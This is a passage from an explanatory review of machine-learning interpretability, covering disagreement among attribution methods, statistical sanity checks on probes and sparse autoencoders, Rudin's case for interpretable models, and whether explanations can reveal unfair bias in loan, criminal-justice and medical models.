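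To measure the problem, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement about individual pixels (0.001).

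Disagreement alone does not show that any of these methods is unfaithful, because each may correctly measure something different. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods can agree when they share a flaw. Developers can even train for agreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the pairs that included it. For Gradient × Input, another of the six methods, the figure was 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations,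 whether or not they are faithful to the model.

The paper reports that 86 per cent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them, but that is 12 of only 14 people. The other two said they would try to measure faithfulness.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers many points, and if researchers test them all without correcting for the number of tests, some will pass by chance.

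*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this exercise with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all the words. They searched every layer for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and found some that passed the usual threshold of statistical significance. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations, and it predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance.

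The correlations were individually weak, and they disappear with the correction for multiple tests, which the researchers had left out on purpose. The probe result is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives each word its own fixed pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. Those patterns do contain information about opinion, but it comes from the words, and the network did not compute it.

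Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split another network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept. To check, they often have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. In the larger models, features from the trained and random versions got similar automated interpretability scores. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

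The scores did not reflect a real difference between the random and trained models. Features from the random models tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, whereas features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

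Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse by keeping the trained language model and fixing parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

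They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and it recovered nearly all of them in an easier test where every feature was equally common. So an autoencoder can find the true features under favourable conditions, but accurate reconstruction does not show that it has found them.

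### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that people tend to group together as "fragility":

- Estimation error: the explanation depends on the sample of data, the random seed or the settings, or it passed a test by luck.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when LIME has to describe a sharply curved model with a straight line.
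- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they show that a probe can read opinions from the activations and claim that the network computes opinions.

The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Interpreting a SHAP score for income as the effect of earning more is also a mismatch.

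The paper's remedy for many mismatches is to run the same method on randomised versions of the network and check whether the real one scores better. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks scores as well, the p-value is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for opinion in film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. A probe can get much of the information about grammar from the identity of each word, so this result doesn't show that the other layers lack that information.

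The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. Here the researchers kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. By the final layer, the figure was about 38 per cent with random layers and clearly higher with trained ones. There was therefore still evidence that the model learns something about geography, but much of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

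The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. An explanation might pass because it reflects something real about the trained network, and still be only one of many that fit.

### Several explanations for one network

The paper gives a minimal example, which can be adapted to the bank. Suppose the bank's network has two internal units, A and B. Each switches on when an applicant has a history of late payments, and the network refuses the applicant if either unit is on. A researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the part of the network responsible for this behaviour. If the researcher switches off B, the network makes the same decisions, so A seems to be the circuit. If the researcher switches off A instead, the decisions are again unchanged, so B seems to be the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because A alone and B alone are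 equally small.

A further experiment settles which account is right. The researcher forces A on for an applicant with no late payments, and the network refuses the applicant. If B were the whole circuit, forcing A on would not have changed the decision. Forcing B on instead also leads to a refusal, which rules out A alone and leaves only the account that includes both units.

More generally, an explanation e is a simplified model that gives answers to questions q about the network, such as what it would output if A were on. Its error is

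L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one e, among those the researcher is willing to consider, has the lowest error. When some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, and dropping questions can only increase it.

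Methods that look only at inputs and outputs provide too little evidence to identify a model's computation, since very different computations can produce the same behaviour. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues describes a different ambiguity, in which models that behave differently get the same scores. Looking inside the network provides more evidence, but large networks often have several routes to the same output. Researchers have found that removing an apparently important component may change nothing, because other components compensate.

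Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of this network, called circuits, computed the function perfectly by themselves, and each circuit had several consistent interpretations as logic gates.

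They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for units that matched their steps. Units counted as a match only if changing them affected the output in the same way as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. This is a much stricter test than switching units off, yet both algorithms passed it perfectly, each in several places in the network. Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large network, so a researcher who finds one good circuit there doesn't know how many others would have done as well.

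*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can also change markedly when researchers swap in equivalent examples of the same concept, and it proposes guarantees of stability. Such guarantees would reduce estimation error but would not solve the problem of the bank's two units, because a method that always returns A and never B is perfectly stable.

Whether people need a unique explanation depends on how they will use it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. At the bank, either A or B is enough to predict refusals. But if an engineer wants late payments to stop counting against applicants and removes only A, the model will still refuse the same people.

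The success of the TopK autoencoder in the easier test gives some support to the view that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many of the fixes so far have themselves been statistical controls, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity. Those who believe researchers should look for the one true algorithm a network implements also need evidence that singles it out. Until they have it, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

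### How researchers and practitioners check

Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56 per cent claimed to test for faithfulness, though few formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 11 per cent reported a study with human users, and 17 per cent proposed a new measure of quality. A language model did the counting and recorded only what each paper claimed, so the 56 per cent includes weak tests as well as strong ones.

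The 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey were less systematic. Fifteen said they had checked that explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to the problem and 12 had used a quantitative measure (they could choose more than one answer). Eight had not checked. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three weren't sure. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

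Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is a poor test of faithfulness, though it may be a good way to find faults in a model. When LIME highlighted "Posting" as a sign of atheism, an expert on religion would have found the explanation absurd, but it described the classifier correctly. A test based on agreement with experts would have penalised LIME for revealing the spurious correlation.

Even so, most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen said explanations had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and only one said not at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. But the respondents were reporting on real projects, and an explanation can help someone notice a bug even if nobody has tested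 its faithfulness, as long as they confirm the bug some other way.

Nine other survey respondents used only models interpretable by design, and none of them checked their explanations with a quantitative measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is because such a model's explanation is faithful by construction, so there is no gap between model and explanation to measure. Seven of the nine said the method had helped significantly.

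## Models built to be interpretable

Rudin thinks people should use models interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument runs:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black-box model everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box.
2. On many high-stakes tasks, a readable model is about as accurate as the best black box.

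Therefore people should use the readable model for those tasks.

She suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stronger rule, under which the organisation must prove that no readable model comes close in accuracy. That would be very hard to prove, since "readable" has no fixed definition, and according to the paper, the rule would almost end the use of black boxes for such decisions.

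### Must explanations be wrong?

An explanation that agrees with a black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and Rudin doubts that anyone should trust it. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may use different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions. According to that explanation, the model rated some defendants high-risk because they are black, although the model never used race.

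The premise is right about explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to answers to narrower questions. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a black box while leaving most of the model undescribed. Rudin replies that such answers are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because people must often combine a prediction with facts that are not in the database. For example, judges are supposed to consider the seriousness of the current crime themselves, but many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. They could see this if the model were readable. This is a good reason to prefer readable models, but it depends on explanations being incomplete, not wrong.

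### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
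- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If typists get 1 per cent of these wrong, more than half of all defendants will have an error in their records.

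A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the points. One such system, for predicting arrest within three years of release, adds points for prior arrests and for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, a total of 1 means 50 per cent, and a total of 4 means 95.3 per cent.

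A generalised additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability of "yes", and g usually converts it to log-odds. β₀ is a baseline. Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how much one feature adds to the total at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Straight lines are often too restrictive. For example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps.

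### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case for readable models. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.

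The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk, so they usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight away, often to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.

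So the data showed how patients fared after treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it. A model that used these data to decide admissions could have sent asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had survived in intensive care.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have rated them low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

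Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with terms for some pairs of features on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on another 4,352. The model's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert could correct this by deleting the term or redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term doesn't shift the average prediction, because the method centres every graph on zero.

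The researchers already knew to look for the asthma effect. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, which is stronger evidence for readability because the original project had missed both patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains these too.

But people needed medical knowledge to see the problem, and the right correction could not be learned from the data. Deleting the asthma term treats asthmatics like other patients, although the doctors believed they were in much greater danger. Measuring how much greater that danger is would require withholding treatment. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that the original model is correct for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care.

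### How much accuracy readable models give up

Caruana and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, slightly higher than boosted trees (0.849) and random forests (0.846), two black-box methods that combine many decision trees.

In a 2018 competition, FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes, and her team won a prize with an additive model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared additive models with black boxes on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The best additive models and boosted trees had the same average AUC, 86.6 per cent. On one set of intensive-care records, though, a random forest scored 86.0 per cent and the best additive model 83.5.

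Rudin explains the lack of a gap by what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

{f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}.

If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. For example, complicated curves often have simpler curves close to them that predict almost as well. Rudin thinks the set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with the same records may behave differently because one falls ill, and no model can predict that from the records. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label has no such noise.

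This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will find one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simpler accurate models exist only under certain assumptions. Even when such models exist, they may be hard to find. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They found that no method was consistently best at classification, and they found no reliable way to predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

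Larger comparisons with black boxes are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 tabular datasets using Elo ratings, which are based on how often one method beats another. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading additive model, was rated 1292, and the best neural network 1569. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the network would win on about five datasets in six. The gap between interpretable models and black boxes can vary widely by dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), where a perfect score is 1, logistic regression scored 0.70 and boosted trees 0.72 on one dataset, but 0.36 and 0.97 on another, although a decision tree reached 0.93 on the second. Additive models do worst where many features interact, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

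Black boxes have also improved, and some neural networks now rank above boosted trees, which Rudin suggested as the standard for readable models to match. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a TabArena ranking in which TabFM, a large neural network for tables, is rated 1883 and the best boosted trees 1483. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a November ranking of a different set of methods, in which another such network has an even bigger lead over boosted trees. These results contrast with Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not.

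These rankings don't separate noisy tasks from the rest, and Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so an interpretable model may still come close to the top-ranked models on many tabular datasets. The second premise therefore needs to be checked on each task against the best current black box. Rudin's weaker rule would require organisations to report this comparison, which would be useful whatever the result.

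### Images

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz point out that nobody has proved a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that Rudin's evidence mostly concerns tabular data with meaningful features. Machine learning often helps most with other kinds of data, such as images. A rule about single pixels would be useless, so researchers have to decide what "readable" means for an image.

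Rudin favours a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a sparrow, it might compare the bird's head and throat with those of known sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. Grote and Buchholz report that a version for breast lesions in mammograms comes close to the best accuracy.

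The meaning of "interpretable" has shifted. A person can follow the final sum in a prototype network, but a deep network still computes the similarities that go into it. The person can see, for example, that the network matched two throats, but not which features the match was based on.

### Readable but unfair

The CORELS rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested, and that a woman with the same age and record will not. Anyone who reads the list can see this difference in treatment, which is an advantage over a black box, but the difference may still be unfair.

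A model that relies on few features can also hide a bias. Chang and colleagues trained several additive models on the COMPAS data. One that concentrated on a few strong features had an almost flat graph for race, while a similarly accurate one showed a strong effect of race. The first model could still have picked up the same information from proxies for race, so its flat graph doesn't show that race plays no part.

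The model that relied on fewer features was also worse than an ordinary EBM for some small groups. Its error (measured by a standard loss) was 0.5 per cent higher overall but 6.5 per cent higher for Asian defendants, though with only 31 of them this is weak evidence by itself. In census data on incomes, the error was 5 per cent higher overall and 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". A feature that matters only to a small group adds little to average accuracy, so a method that favours models with few features tends to drop it.

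Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) show more generally, in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, that every simple prediction function in their formal framework has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and more equitable. This is a reason not to assume that simple models are fairer, but it doesn't show that the black box a company actually trains will be such an alternative.

### Curves that mislead

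Each curve in an additive model correctly shows what the model does with a feature. People easily read more into it. Suppose two of the bank's features, late payments and late-payment fees, always have the same value in the data. Then for any function k,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + k(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − k(x₂)]

whenever x₁ = x₂. The model can add any k to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing a single prediction on this data. The curve for fees could rise, stay flat or fall, so its shape is no evidence of how fees are related to repayment. The choice starts to matter when the bank waives someone's fees, because the different versions then give different predictions.

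Features in real data are rarely identical, but weaker correlations have a similar effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves of the features correlated with it.

The training method affects the shapes too. On intensive-care records, Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They think the dips are real, because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, tree-based methods still learned a jump at 225.

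Some models built to be interpretable are still hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the top six for each of three patients. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pair terms in standard additive models are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, the restricted model was as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as standard models with them.

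### Readable language models

Rudin's argument is weakest for language models. In a position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that these models have no known readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools. One way around this is to have an opaque language model produce a readable model for a particular task, as in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026).

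The company Guide Labs has tried to make the language model itself more readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Near its output is a layer that represents the text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections". The score for each possible word y is a sum:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. The sum is exact because the model computes its output this way. Users can also turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes.

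The loss of accuracy seems modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale.

Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is readable. An ordinary network still determines which concepts are present, in a way users can't follow. The labels can also be incomplete. In one of the company's examples, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The contribution shown for the concept would be correct, but an auditor looking for gender bias would see only the label "sports".

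## Diagnosing bias from an explanation

The second premise of the bias argument is that a person can tell from an explanation whether a model is unfairly biased. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not be enough, because fairness also depends on facts about the applicants that the explanation leaves out.

### Three definitions of fairness

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, reviews many formal criteria of fairness. Three of the best known are below. A is the applicant's group, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the loan, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it.

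- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would not. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Counterfactual fairness: the model would have made the same prediction about a person if they had belonged to the other group, and if everything that depends on their group had changed too.

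None of these criteria uses attribution scores. To check demographic parity, an auditor needs the model's decisions and each applicant's group. Equalised odds also requires the true outcomes, which a bank doesn't have for the people it refused. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's other features.

The criteria can also conflict. If the two groups repay at different rates, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only by approving good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless to the bank. So an auditor has to choose a criterion before looking for a violation, and can't use an explanation of the model to decide which one.

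### A loan decided by neighbourhood

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who lives in a favoured neighbourhood and refuses everyone else. Two groups of equal size apply, and 80 per cent of group a live in the favoured neighbourhood, compared with 40 per cent of group b. The model approves 60 per cent of applicants, so its average output is 0.6. The output for a refused member of group b is 0, and SHAP divides the difference from the average, −0.6, between the two features, neighbourhood and group.

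Interventional SHAP gives group a score of 0 and neighbourhood a score of −0.6, because the model ignores group. Conditional SHAP also gives credit for what one feature reveals about another. Knowing that the applicant belongs to group b lowers the expected output from 0.6 to 0.4, and then knowing the neighbourhood lowers it to 0. In the other order, neighbourhood lowers it from 0.6 to 0 and group adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives these scores:

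| Version of SHAP | Group | Neighbourhood | Approval rates (a and b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.6 | 80% and 40% |
| Conditional | −0.1 | −0.5 | 80% and 40% |

The model approves members of group a twice as often whichever version the auditor uses. An auditor who saw only the interventional scores might conclude that group membership made no difference. It makes no difference to the model's calculation, but the approval rates still violate demographic parity.

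The SHAP scores also don't show whether the model meets the other two criteria. If everyone in the favoured neighbourhood would repay and nobody else would, the model satisfies equalised odds. If repayment is unrelated to neighbourhood in both groups, the model violates equalised odds, because it approves 80 per cent of the good borrowers in group a and 40 per cent in group b. The scores are the same in both cases because calculating them doesn't involve the true outcomes. Counterfactual fairness depends on why the groups live where they do. If housing discrimination kept members of group b out of the favoured neighbourhood, some of them would have lived there and got the loan had they belonged to group a, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

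SHAP can still help break down a gap. Each applicant's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the difference between the two groups' average totals equals the gap in approval rates, which is 40 percentage points here. Interventional SHAP attributes all 40 points to neighbourhood, and conditional SHAP attributes 20 to neighbourhood and 20 to group. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) describes earlier work that used this additivity to measure unfairness. With dozens of features, such a breakdown could show an auditor where to look. But the auditor could get the total gap by counting approvals, and the breakdown doesn't show whether neighbourhood is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. If the model used a low debt ratio instead of neighbourhood, with the same percentages, the scores would be the same.

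Some researchers have tried to detect discrimination directly from the scores. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) calls SHAP an excellent choice for this. Papanikou and colleagues describe a definition of demographic parity that requires the protected attribute to have a small average absolute SHAP score. The neighbourhood model passes this test under interventional SHAP because the group attribute scores 0 for every applicant, yet the model approves one group at twice the rate of the other.

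### Fair procedures

A defender of explanations could reply that people need them to judge whether the process is fair, not to measure outcomes. Procedural fairness requires a decision to rest on acceptable grounds and to apply those grounds in the same way to everyone. Popoola and Sheppard imagine a violation that comparing approvals would miss. Two applicants who are identical except for their group both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

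People can't judge whether a model's grounds for a prediction are acceptable without knowing which features it uses. According to Papanikou and colleagues, deciding whether a feature is acceptable can involve asking whether people chose it, whether it was measured accurately, whether using it invades their privacy and whether it causes the outcome. An explanation can show which features to ask these questions about, but it can't answer them.

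Papanikou and colleagues tested how well explanations reveal unfair procedures. They trained random forests to predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, using 1994 census survey data and newer data from California and Louisiana. They explained predictions for samples of men and women, averaged the scores within each group and compared the averages. The LIME and SHAP columns below show men's average score for sex minus women's, among people the model predicted to be high earners.

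| Data | Gap between men and women in high-income predictions | Gap after removing sex | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 survey | 16.5 points | 15.2 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 points | 6.4 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 points | 12.9 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |

Both methods correctly showed that the models' use of sex favoured men in all three datasets. The difference was largest in Louisiana, where the gap in predictions was also largest. Counterfactual explanations similarly showed that, among people predicted to be low earners, women generally needed more changes to their records than men did to be predicted high earners.

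However, the size of the SHAP difference did not reliably indicate the size of the gap in predictions. The SHAP difference was about five times as large in California as in the 1994 data, although the gap was smaller. This is probably because the 1994 data include marital status and family relationship, which are both strongly correlated with sex. When the researchers removed sex and retrained the model, the SHAP scores for these two proxies rose and the gap hardly changed. An auditor who took the low SHAP score for sex as evidence of a small gap would have been wrong. Removing race from the 1994 data didn't reduce the gap between white and Black people either, which went from 9.9 to 10.2 points.

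How an auditor averages the scores also matters. Sex looked about equally important for men and women when the averages ignored the scores' signs, but averages that kept the signs showed that it mostly raised men's predictions and lowered women's.

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations have potential for detecting bias if people use them carefully. They found that replacing the top-ranked features changed the predictions more than replacing random ones, and took this as evidence that people can trust the rankings. Within the limits of deletion tests, this suggests that the top-ranked features matter to the model. But the researchers had already measured the gaps from the predictions and knew which protected attributes to examine. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can help trace a known gap to particular features than that explanations can reveal an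 unknown gap.

Explanations may also be worse for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) argues that an explanation's quality should not depend on group membership, but finds that with popular methods it still does. An auditor could then have the least accurate information about the people the audit is meant to protect.

### Whether people recognise a proxy

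*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) tested the second premise directly on people. The study showed 350 members of the public loan applications and a model's predictions of who would repay on time, and asked for their own judgements. The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges.

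In the first round, each participant saw ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was two-thirds of its rate for men. Under American anti-discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths counts as evidence of adverse impact. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The model was a logistic regression and the chart came from its weights, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the results.

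The chart helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. People who saw the chart were also more accurate, but the researchers had skewed the outcomes against women to create the bias, so copying the model's bias improved accuracy.

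Before a second round, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some participants who saw universities which of them had mostly female students. Without the chart, people who learned both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become more equal. With the chart, people in the university conditions both noticed the unfairness and approved more women.

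So the explanation was useful once people knew about the gap in approvals and how the proxy worked. Professional auditors might do better than the public without this help, but they would face less obvious proxies than women's colleges. Popoola and Sheppard recount how Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which the company later dropped, marked down graduates of all-women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's". Anyone could have spotted the word in an explanation, but a reader would see the problem with a college's name only if they knew who studies there.

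### Shortcuts in medical images

The best-documented examples of explanations helping to find a model's faults involve spurious correlations in X-rays. The explanations were one clue among several, and experiments confirmed what the models were doing.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in about 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1 per cent of the NIH images. A network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both places, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

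The researchers suspected that the pneumonia network was recognising which hospital an image came from. They trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from the two training sites. Heatmaps for this second network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but they did not explain the pneumonia network. Most regions of an image were also enough by themselves to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have fixed the problem.

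Zech and colleagues confirmed their suspicion by changing the training data. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when that was a better predictor of pneumonia. When both training sites had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 0.1 per cent of the NIH images showed pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

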